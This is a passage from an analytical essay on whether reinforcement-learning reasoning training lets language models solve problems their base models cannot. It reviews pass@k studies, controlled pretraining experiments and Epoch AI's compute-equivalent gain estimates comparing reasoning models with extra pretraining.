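The result did not hold on MATH-500 and AMC23, two easier sets where the base model soon found sound solutions too, or on Minerva, where the trained model showed no improvement. Wen and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter model to judge the reasoning because there were too many solutions for people to read. They ran the judge several times on each chain and checked some of the hardest cases by hand, but a judge this small will make mistakes on competition mathematics.

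Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection. They removed AIME problems that the 7-billion-parameter base model could sometimes answer without any reasoning, which left 18, and read the successful solutions to the hardest of these. The base model had at least one sound solution for five problems, and the trained model had one for four. These numbers are too small to settle the question. Their programming results are better evidence, because code that passes a full set of tests is rarely a lucky guess. The base models overtook the trained ones there too.

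Wen and colleagues also offer a proof that GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used, favours sound reasoning even though it rewards only answers. Let α be the chance that a sound chain leads to the right answer, β the chance that an unsound one does, and q the share of chains that are sound. The average reward is μ = qα + (1 − q)β. With σ as the standard deviation of the rewards in a large group, the average advantages are

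sound chain: (1 − q)(α − β)/σ

unsound chain: −q(α − β)/σ

If α is greater than β, training makes sound chains more likely. For example, with q = 0.1, α = 0.9 and β = 0.1, a sound chain has an average advantage of about 1.9 and an unsound one about −0.2. But the proof requires a group with both successes and failures, and it concerns chains the model already writes. The proof explains why reasoning improves without showing that training can find a solution the base would never write.

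### Can training reach what the base never solves?

The main obstacle is that GRPO learns nothing from a problem if every attempt fails. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, about 15% of DeepSeek's groups of 16 attempts would contain at least one success. At 0.01%, only about 1 group in 600 would.

Training can still overcome this obstacle by improving the parts of a solution. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning makes the model better at small sub-tasks that the base can already solve, and that the model then combines them into solutions the base never produced. In the earlier example of a 25-step problem, a base that gets each step right 70% of the time solves the whole problem in about 1 attempt in 7,500, so even 256 attempts have only a 3% chance of including a correct solution. If practice on shorter problems raises the accuracy of each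 step to 95%, the model solves the whole problem in 28% of attempts. The solution is then new for practical purposes, even though the base could already do each step.

The dispute is therefore partly about where to draw the line between "rare" and "absent". It is more useful to ask how often reinforcement learning lets a model solve problems that its base would not solve in any practical number of attempts, and the results of the experiments conflict on this.

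The best-known positive result comes from ProRL, a method of prolonged reinforcement learning. According to *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), it extends what a model can solve on tasks where the base did poorly, particularly puzzles built from letters on a grid. *RL Grokking Recipe* reports a larger gain in its own experiment. A chat model with 4 billion parameters solved none of a family of synthetic puzzles in 128 attempts each, then solved all of them after reinforcement learning in stages. It is hard to explain this gain as rare successes becoming common, because a model with even a 0.1% chance per attempt would have solved some of the 100 test puzzles before the training.

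ProRL did much less for ordinary mathematics. *MATH-Beyond* (Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, 2025) collected school-level competition problems that small open models had failed in 1,024 attempts. Stronger models had confirmed the reference answers, so errors in them are unlikely to explain the failures. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with ProRL still did poorly on these problems with 1,024 attempts, as did other models trained by reinforcement learning. Even the few problems they solved overstate what training added, because the base model would probably solve a few on a second run. A model with a 1-in-1,024 chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 37% chance of failing all 1,024.

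A change in overall pass@k can also hide gains. Mayilvahanan and colleagues define expansion as the share of problems that only the trained model solves and shrinkage as the share that only the base solves. The change in pass@k is

pass@k after − pass@k before = expansion − shrinkage

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that a base model had failed in 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, but a larger number of other problems stopped being solvable, so the total fell. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) suggests that early training concentrates on solutions that already work, which can narrow what the model solves, while prolonged training explores more widely. However, pass@256 fell in the 450-step experiment, so more steps alone do not guarantee wider exploration, at least on a small set of problems.

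A little outside help seems to make it easier to expand the range of problems a model can solve. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used 256 attempts per problem to find the limit of each model's ability. In each of three rounds, they fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 problems near that limit before applying reinforcement learning. Across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the starting models, whereas plain reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Reinforcement learning cannot account for all of the improvement, because the teacher supplied solutions that the model had not found. R1's worked examples, by contrast, came mostly from a model with the same base.

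### What changes inside a solution

Two experiments from autumn 2026 examined what the training changes. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) took 29 simple word problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The base model solved every one within 64 attempts. In a longer experiment, much of the gain came from the model learning early on to present answers in the required format. A further 2,000 steps raised accuracy on a lenient measure from 30.0% to 40.8%, which the paper attributes to better reasoning. This supports the suspicion that some of R1-Zero's rise from 15.6% on the AIME came from formatting, but also suggests that formatting does not explain all of it.

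*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) replaced 4.3% to 4.7% of a 4-billion-parameter base model's tokens during generation. This recovered 85% to 100% of the pass@1 gain from reinforcement learning on each year's AIME.

The training's contribution can still be large, because a few decisions can make a solution that the base could write in principle too unlikely to appear in practice. A solution of 1,000 tokens would contain about 45 replacements. If the base had an 80% chance of making each of those choices correctly by itself, and the solution needed all of them, the base would succeed about once in 23,000 attempts.

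### An experiment with controlled pretraining

Nobody outside the companies knows exactly what Qwen, GPT-4o or V3-Base learned in pretraining, so nobody can be sure which solutions were new to these models. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by pretraining their own 100-million-parameter models on 10 billion tokens of artificial arithmetic problems.

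Zhang and colleagues generated each problem from a diagram of which quantities depend on which, then turned it into a short story, such as one about animals in a zoo. The number of arithmetic operations set the difficulty, and pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. They then trained copies of the same base model with reinforcement learning, each on about 200,000 samples from one of four difficulty ranges, and tested every copy. An answer counted only if every intermediate step was also right, which mostly rules out lucky answers.

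On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but not pass@128, whichever range of problems it trained on, which matches the pattern Yue and colleagues found. On harder problems, training on 11 to 14 operations, which the base could still solve occasionally, raised pass@128 by up to 42 points. It helped even on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base almost never solved. Training on much easier or much harder problems did not bring the same gains.

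Zhang and colleagues also varied the base model's pretraining data. They pretrained models on one kind of story at all levels of difficulty and added different amounts of a second kind, only in its simplest form, with two operations. They then applied reinforcement learning to an equal mixture of both kinds. When the second kind made up 0% or 0.1% of pretraining, the model failed to transfer its skill to that kind. At 1%, it succeeded even on problems with 20 operations, and pass@128 rose by up to 60 points. The reinforcement learning was the same each time, so the difference came from pretraining.

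They also compared ways of splitting a fixed compute budget between reinforcement learning and mid-training, the extra stage of text prediction on chosen material. A combination of the two beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8 points on the hardest problems. If OpenAI mid-trained GPT-4o's base before making o1, that stage may have raised o1's score directly and also made the later reinforcement learning more effective.

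These models are thousands of times smaller than V3-Base and were trained only on arithmetic stories, so the 1% threshold and the sizes of the gains won't carry over. But the experiment shows that both sides of the dispute can be right about the same training method, because the method brings no new solutions on problems that pretraining already covers well but can bring many on problems just beyond those.

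### Pass@k on the hard benchmarks

No published test seems to compare a base model's pass@k with that of its reasoning model on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. The closest is Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), which reports 32 runs of one reasoning model, GPT-5, on the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3. GPT-5 solved 29% of the problems in a single run and 46% in at least one of the 32. Each doubling of the number of runs added less than the one before, from 5.4 points for the first doubling to 1.5 for the last. Epoch AI then picked ten unsolved problems at random and tried each 100 more times without success.

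FrontierMath is well suited to this test because its answers are hard to guess. Together, all the models that Epoch AI had run by October 2025 had solved 57% of the problems, and it estimated that further runs would not raise that figure above 70%. By June 2026 the best models scored about 87% on the corrected problems, according to Digital Applied (2026). Some of that rise came from the corrections. The rest must include problems that the 2025 models would probably not have solved even with many more attempts, but the newer models also had better bases, so the gain cannot all be due to reinforcement learning.

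In a single run, o1 solved 9% of FrontierMath, while GPT-4o solved at most one problem. How to interpret that gain depends heavily on how many problems GPT-4o would solve at least once over many runs, which has not been reported. If GPT-4o has a 0.1% chance on every problem, it would solve about 23% of the set at least once in 256 runs, and o1's 9% could consist entirely of successes that had become more common. If it has no chance on nearly all of them, it would still be close to zero after 256 runs, and the training would have made new problems solvable. Epoch AI could distinguish these cases by running GPT-4o a few hundred times.

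The same test on Humanity's Last Exam would have to leave out the multiple-choice questions, which make up about a quarter of the exam. Random guessing among five options finds the right one within 20 attempts 99% of the time, so those questions would soon look solved. Anyone with enough computing power could run the test on V3-Base and R1 with the remaining questions. DeepSeek reports that R1 solved 90.0% of the 2024 AIME within 64 attempts, but gives no such figure for V3-Base.

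### Do stronger bases gain more?

DeepSeek's early experiments suggest that the gain depends on the base model. Pure reinforcement learning failed to improve the AIME scores of two small models, with 7 and 16 billion parameters, but worked on models with 32, 230 and 671 billion. One likely reason is that a weak base more often fails every attempt in a group.

Size is only part of base strength, however, as later results collected in *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) show alongside DeepSeek's own. All the models below had reinforcement learning without first imitating a reasoning model's solutions in post-training:

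| Base model | Trained by | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| V3-Base, 671 billion | DeepSeek (R1-Zero) | 77.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | DeepSeek | 47.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | Open-Reasoner-Zero project | 48.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | VAPO project | 60.4% |
| MiMo, 7 billion | Xiaomi | 56.4% |
| Qwen2-Math, 7 billion | DeepSeek | 22.3% |

Xiaomi's 7-billion-parameter model scored higher than DeepSeek's version of a base more than four times as large, though the test had only 30 problems, so the difference could be chance. Chance is much less likely to explain its 34-point lead over the other 7-billion-parameter model. A base's pretraining can evidently matter as much as its size. Zhang and colleagues cite similar evidence from Llama bases, which respond less well to reinforcement learning than Qwen bases but catch up after mid-training on worked reasoning.

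The three results for Qwen2.5-32B also show that a small gain may be due to a poor training recipe. DeepSeek trained this base for more than 10,000 steps, about as many as R1-Zero, and reached 47.0%. VAPO scored 13 points higher with the same base.

DeepSeek also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on the 800,000 examples it had prepared for R1:

| Benchmark | Reinforcement learning | Distillation from R1 |
|---|---|---|
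| AIME 2024 | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| MATH-500 | 91.6% | 94.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% |

The 32-billion-parameter model could thus learn a much better way of reasoning through distillation from R1, which had a stronger base, than it could develop through its own reinforcement learning. Yue and colleagues saw the same contrast in pass@k. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 scored well above its base at every k, unlike the models trained by reinforcement learning alone.

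For a company with a weak base, imitation may therefore be the better choice, though it still requires a teacher with strong pretraining. Reinforcement learning can further improve a distilled model. Skywork, an open project, used it to raise the AIME score of DeepSeek's distilled 32-billion-parameter model from 72.6% to 79.7%.

### What one pair leaves out

Statisticians use the word interaction when the effect of one cause depends on another. In the notation used earlier, with a large base L and a small base M, the interaction between reasoning training and the base is

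[S(L, P₁, T₁) − S(L, P₀, T₀)] − [S(M, P₁, T₁) − S(M, P₀, T₀)]

The first bracket is the method's gain on the large base and the second is its gain on the small one. If the result is zero, the method adds the same number of points to both. A same-base pair supplies only the first bracket. Suppose that training raises a large base's score from 10% to 50%. The pair shows this 40-point gain whether the same training would take a small base from 5% to 45% or leave it at 5%. In the first case extra pretraining hardly affects the gain, and in the second the whole gain depends on having the larger base.

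In DeepSeek's results on the 2024 AIME, R1-Zero scored 38.7 points higher than V3, and the reinforcement-learning version of Qwen2-Math-7B scored 14.4 points higher than Alibaba's chat version. By this rough comparison, the larger base gained about 24 points more. In relative terms, the smaller base gained more, because its score rose by a factor of 2.8 and the larger one's by a factor of 2.0. Whether strong bases gain more therefore depends on the measure. The controls also differ, since V3 had already learned from a reasoning model.

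OpenAI's smaller models allow a second, rougher comparison on FrontierMath. o1 gained about 9 points over GPT-4o. o1-mini scored only 1% or 2%, so it cannot have gained more than about 2 points over GPT-4o mini, its likely control. That implies an interaction of roughly 7 points, if OpenAI trained the two reasoning models in similar ways. But o3-mini, which probably also had a small base, scored 8% to 11% only weeks after o1's release. Better training, perhaps including distillation from a larger model, had apparently made up for most of the small base's disadvantage.

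## How much extra pretraining would match the gain?

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4o would have needed roughly ten times as much pretraining compute to match o1 on a test of PhD-level science questions. The estimate is very uncertain, and the same approach gives no usable figure for Humanity's Last Exam or FrontierMath. But it lets us compare method and scale in terms of compute. o1 probably took less than 20% more training compute than GPT-4o, so if the estimate is right, its method achieved the gain with far less compute than extra pretraining would have needed.

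### Converting a score into compute

Epoch AI calls this factor the compute-equivalent gain. To calculate it, Epoch AI takes a family of models from one developer, such as the GPT series, and plots each model's score on a benchmark against its pretraining compute. It then fits an S-shaped curve, which can be written as

S(C) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b log₁₀ C))

Here C is pretraining compute, and a and b are the numbers that make the curve fit the scores best. The next step is to find C*, the compute at which the curve reaches the reasoning model's score. Dividing by C₀, the compute that went into the chat model, gives the gain:

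CEG = C* / C₀

The curve becomes a straight line if each score S is converted to log-odds, ln(S/(1 − S)). Every tenfold increase in compute then adds the same amount, b. If the chat model lies on the curve, the gain is

CEG = 10^((L₁ − L₀)/b)

where L₁ and L₀ are the log-odds of the reasoning model's score and the chat model's. Suppose the chat model scores 50% and the reasoning model 75%. Their log-odds are 0 and 1.10. If tenfold compute adds 1.10, the gain is 10x. If tenfold compute adds only 0.55, the gain is 100x. The slope b sits in the exponent, so halving it squares the answer.

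### Epoch AI's estimates

On GPQA Diamond, Epoch AI found a gain of about 9x from GPT-4o to o1 at high effort. It repeated the calculation on competition mathematics and with other reasoning models, and made a separate estimate for Anthropic's Claude models. Results for the two families were broadly similar, with gains between 1x (no gain) and 100x and a central estimate of around 10x. Epoch AI thinks this is plausibly a larger improvement than the Transformer architecture, at least on these benchmarks.

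The gain varies a lot between tests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain with a large thinking budget was four times as high on a mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond. On about a tenth of the benchmarks where Epoch AI had scores for both reasoning models and their non-reasoning counterparts, the reasoning models were essentially no better, a gain of 1x.

Epoch AI could not make an estimate for V3 and R1 because it had too few DeepSeek models to fit a curve. V3 was also trained on a reasoning model's answers, which would have made any estimate hard to interpret.

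Epoch AI gives several caveats about its estimate. The gain includes the effect of longer thinking, so it depends on how many tokens the tester allows, and higher limits tended to give larger gains. The data are sparse, and test questions may have leaked into some models' training. A very large gain may also correspond to a training run that nobody could carry out because there isn't enough text.

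Another problem probably makes the estimates too low. Newer GPT models had better pretraining methods as well as more compute, but the fitted curve attributes all their improvement to compute. Suppose a model used 10 times as much compute as its predecessor, and better methods made each operation three times as effective. Its score would rise as much as if compute alone had grown 30-fold. If reasoning training produced an equal rise, the curve would equate it to a 10-fold increase in compute, although a developer using unchanged methods would have needed a 30-fold increase.

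The gain may also depend on the size of the model. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which a better architecture is worth 1.1x in a small training run and 4x in one with 100,000 times the compute. Reasoning training could behave the same way, since DeepSeek's pure reinforcement learning failed on its two smallest models. If so, a figure of 9x at GPT-4o's scale might be too low for a much larger base model.

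### Why the method breaks down on the hard benchmarks

On Humanity's Last Exam, the rise from GPT-4o's 2.7% to o1's 8.0% is 1.14 in log-odds. Converting that gain into equivalent pretraining compute requires knowing how quickly ordinary models improve on the exam as their pretraining grows. Sampling error in the two scores also makes the gain uncertain. The log-odds of a score p on n questions has a standard error of 1/√(np(1 − p)), which gives a 95% interval of 0.86 to 1.42 for the gain.

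| Log-odds added by tenfold compute | Compute-equivalent gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2.28 | 3.2x | 2.4x to 4.2x |
| 1.14 | 10x | 6x to 18x |
| 0.57 | 100x | 32x to 315x |

The choice of row matters more than the interval within it, and the exam is little help in choosing. Chat models from before GPT-4o would mostly have scored near zero, where guessing accounts for much of the total, so their scores would be of little use for estimating the slope. The exam's filter also lowered the scores of the models used to choose its questions, including both models in this pair.

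Subtracting the part of a score that comes from guessing would help in principle. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) does this for WeirdML V2, a test of machine-learning tasks. But the score that guessing alone would earn on Humanity's Last Exam is unknown. Subtracting 2 points from both scores would nearly double the rise in log-odds, from 1.14 to 2.20, and would change the fitted slope.

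FrontierMath gives even stranger results. If GPT-4o solved one of the 290 problems and o1 solved 26, the log-odds rise by 3.35. With a slope of 1.14, that is a gain of almost 900x. If GPT-4o solved none, its log-odds are minus infinity and the gain is infinite.

The choice of control can change the result just as much. With the same slope, o3's gain is about 1,100x with GPT-4o as the control and about 3x with GPT-4.1, assuming both controls had the same pretraining compute. Neither number is a reliable estimate of the gain from reasoning training, because both come from comparing small counts of solved problems on a scale that stretches differences near zero.

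### GPT-4.5 as a test of scale

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, shows more directly what extra pretraining can do, because it had about ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute and no reasoning training comparable to o1's. *GPT 4.5* quotes Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, describing the aim as "another 10x jump".

GPT-4.5 seems to have improved about as much as expected from its compute, though it disappointed many people. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* estimated the effect of scale from eight Llama 3 models, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, that Meta released within eight months in 2024. Meta had little time to improve its methods between releases, so the curve mostly reflects compute. GPT-4.5's lead over GPT-4 was at least as large as the curve implied.

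Scores for GPT-4.5 on the two hard benchmarks are difficult to find, so a general index has to serve. Anthropic keeps an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 gives its scores beside OpenAI's pretraining losses in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026):

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
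|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had the best base of the four models but ranked third on the index. Extra pretraining put it 10 points above GPT-4o, while o1 scored 15.5 points above GPT-4o with no visible change in loss. The matching losses also fit the inference that o1 and GPT-4o share a base.

These scores allow a rough compute-equivalent gain. If the index rises in a straight line with the logarithm of pretraining compute, and GPT-4.5 used G times as much as GPT-4o, then

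CEG of o1 = G^(15.5/10)

G is uncertain because the tenfold figure compares GPT-4.5 with GPT-4, not with GPT-4o:

| GPT-4o's pretraining compute | G | CEG of o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Three times GPT-4's | 3.3 | 6x |
| Equal to GPT-4's | 10 | 35x |
| Half of GPT-4's | 20 | 104x |

Epoch AI's 9x falls near the bottom of this range. The agreement is loose, but the check doesn't depend on the curve Epoch AI fitted to GPQA Diamond.

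GPT-4.5 also differs from GPT-4o in more than compute. OpenAI pretrained it later, probably with better data and methods. Its chat training was also newer, and by early 2025 could have included some solutions from reasoning models. If any of this helped, the extra compute alone added less than 10 points, and matching o1's gain would take more compute than the table suggests.

For the hard benchmarks, the available comparison is between GPT-4o and the reasoning models. On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-4o scored 2.7% and o1 scored 8.0%. The newsletter Understanding AI reports 13.4% for o3-mini at high effort. On FrontierMath, the three models scored 0%, 9% and 11%, respectively. Pretraining compute cannot explain o3-mini's lead, since its base was probably the smallest. But the makers of Humanity's Last Exam did not use o3-mini when they filtered the questions, which may have helped its score there.

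A GPT-4.5 score on Humanity's Last Exam would be an unreliable way to find the missing slope, because the exam's makers filtered its questions against GPT-4o but not against GPT-4.5. Suppose that GPT-4.5 used ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4o, which is only one of the possibilities in the table above. A score of 8.0% would then imply that o1's gain was equivalent to 10x the pretraining compute, and a score of 4.7% would imply 100x. The exam has enough questions to separate those two scores. But even much weaker chat models that weren't used in the filtering scored between 3.8% and 5.5%, so a GPT-4.5 score of around 5% could come entirely from the filtering rather than from scale.

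### Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI's GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, although each earlier generation of GPT had used about 100 times as much as the one before. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the decrease to larger gains from adding compute to post-training than to pretraining.

Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Reasoning training then gave them a productive way to use more compute in post-training. At a 100-to-1 ratio, tripling post-training compute raises the total by only 2%, while tripling pretraining compute nearly triples it. Epoch AI judged that tripling post-training compute was at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute.

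In its round-number illustration, GPT-4.5 might have cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. With the new techniques, the same $2 million of post-training could bring a model with $20 million of pretraining to the same performance, reducing the total from $202 million to $22 million.

According to Epoch AI, OpenAI didn't apply the new techniques to GPT-4.5 itself because it lacked time. Reinforcement learning takes longer and costs more with a larger network. OpenAI would also have needed more high-quality training problems and more experiments to find a recipe that worked at that size. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were ahead in programming. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says he believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Claude model and saw this as "a big disaster".

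Epoch AI's account is plausible, but it isn't an independent measurement of the gain. Like the compute-equivalent gain itself, the tenfold saving is a rough estimate from limited data, and OpenAI has not published GPT-5's compute. GPT-5's success is also partly due to long answers at test time. Pretraining losses provide some outside support. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that GPT-4.5's loss was close to GPT-5.5's, a later model, while GPT-5.2's was still close to GPT-4's. GPT-5 came out before GPT-5.2, so its base was probably weaker than GPT-4.5's, and most of its advantage must have come from later stages.

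The saving applies only to the final training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5. If OpenAI used a larger model to write training examples for GPT-5, some of the larger model's compute arguably belongs in GPT-5's total.

Epoch AI expected the reversal to be temporary, because post-training would soon be a large part of the budget and OpenAI was adding many more processors. It therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

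### A jump or a faster trend?

A compute-equivalent gain describes a single step, such as the one from GPT-4o to o1, so it can't show whether progress afterwards returned to its old pace. That would require scores over several years.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024. Progress on a separate measure from the evaluation group METR, based on how long tasks take a person, sped up by 40% in October 2024. The October date fits the arrival of reasoning models better, because o1-preview came out in September, five months after the April speedup. However, a date estimated from a few record scores could easily be off by some months.

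In its 2026 analysis, Epoch AI fitted eight possible curves to earlier results on four measures and checked how well each curve predicted the next six months. Three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: the capabilities index, METR's measure and a mathematics index that includes FrontierMath. Across these three, the most accurate predictions used one straight line for reasoning models and another for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast.

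If this is right, 10x is only the initial jump, and a forecaster who treated o1 as a one-time gain would have predicted too little progress. But several other accelerating curves fitted individual measures well. Reinforcement learning, long chains of thought and heavier test-time compute also arrived within a few months of each other, so the trend can't separate their effects any better than a comparison of two models with the same base can.

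Progress on WeirdML V2, the fourth measure, did not speed up. The benchmark allows models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have trained less heavily for those conditions. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so an acceleration could have gone unnoticed. The three measures on which progress did speed up focus on mathematics and programming, so progress in other subjects may not have sped up as much.

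In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread with later additions, nostalgebraist (2024) argues that the 2024 acceleration was specific to OpenAI's results. Progress in Anthropic's best scores sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suggests that large-scale reasoning training had the same effect at both companies, but at different times. However, Anthropic had already released a model with a thinking mode in February 2025, so this explanation works only if the amount of reinforcement learning matters more than when it was first used. Anthropic's base models also improved between early 2025 and spring 2026, which could account for part of its acceleration.

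### Pretraining compute and pretraining quality

"More pretraining" can mean more compute or a better base model, and one can increase without the other. Comparing two models built from the same base holds both fixed. A compute-equivalent gain expresses the difference between the models only in terms of pretraining compute, so it depends on how well developers used compute at the time.

Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that loss, a measure of model quality, is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 corresponds to a typical probability of about 40% for the correct token, and GPT-4.5's loss of 0.876 to about 42%. OpenAI's chart shows these losses by date. Raschka would also like to see them plotted against training compute, which would show how much of the improvement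 came from scale.

Anthropic's Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities, and that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports Anthropic's clarification that this figure includes reinforcement learning. A reply in the thread notes that the largest models may have used more, since Kaplan said only "most". Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all require it.

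As methods improve, matching a given gain through pretraining takes less compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halves every six to eight months. At those rates, that compute would fall tenfold in 20 to 27 months. Matching o1 by pretraining alone would therefore have taken ten times GPT-4o's compute with GPT-4o's methods, but with the methods of late 2026 it might take no more compute than GPT-4o used.

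Epoch AI's Claude estimate assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training. Loss also helps check this assumption. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic measured a loss of 0.279 for the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its October 2024 update and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a better base is unlikely to explain the improvement. The index rose from 130 to 132.9 with the update, and then to 140.5 with Claude 3.7. The first increase suggests that ordinary post-training can add a few points by itself, so it may also account for part of the second.

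Loss also has limits as a measure. Faisal (2026) notes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that each company measures loss on its own data, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable. Kaplan also argues that a low loss guarantees a certain level of capability, but that reinforcement learning can later add a great deal even to a model with a high loss.

o1's gain can also be expressed as a fall in loss. GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, and its index score was 10 points higher. If scores rise in proportion to the fall in loss, o1's 15.5-point gain would correspond to a fall of 0.043. Cotra and Denain found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. At that pace, OpenAI would have needed two years to achieve that fall through pretraining. After February 2026 the pace rose to about 0.156 a year, and the same fall would take just over three months.

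This conversion doesn't hold for the later models. GPT-6.2 Astra had a loss of 0.761 and an index score of 176.4. Its loss was 0.141 lower than o3's, which at GPT-4.5's rate should have added about 50 points. It scored only 27 points higher than o3, even though it had presumably had more reinforcement learning. METR researchers have suggested that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, which could explain why loss broke its trend when the capability indices did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) stresses that this is a hypothesis.

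The cause of the faster fall in loss is disputed too. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of accumulated research at once, along with unused compute. On that account, better methods and greater scale arrived in the same few months, and we can't tell from the loss curve alone how much each contributed.
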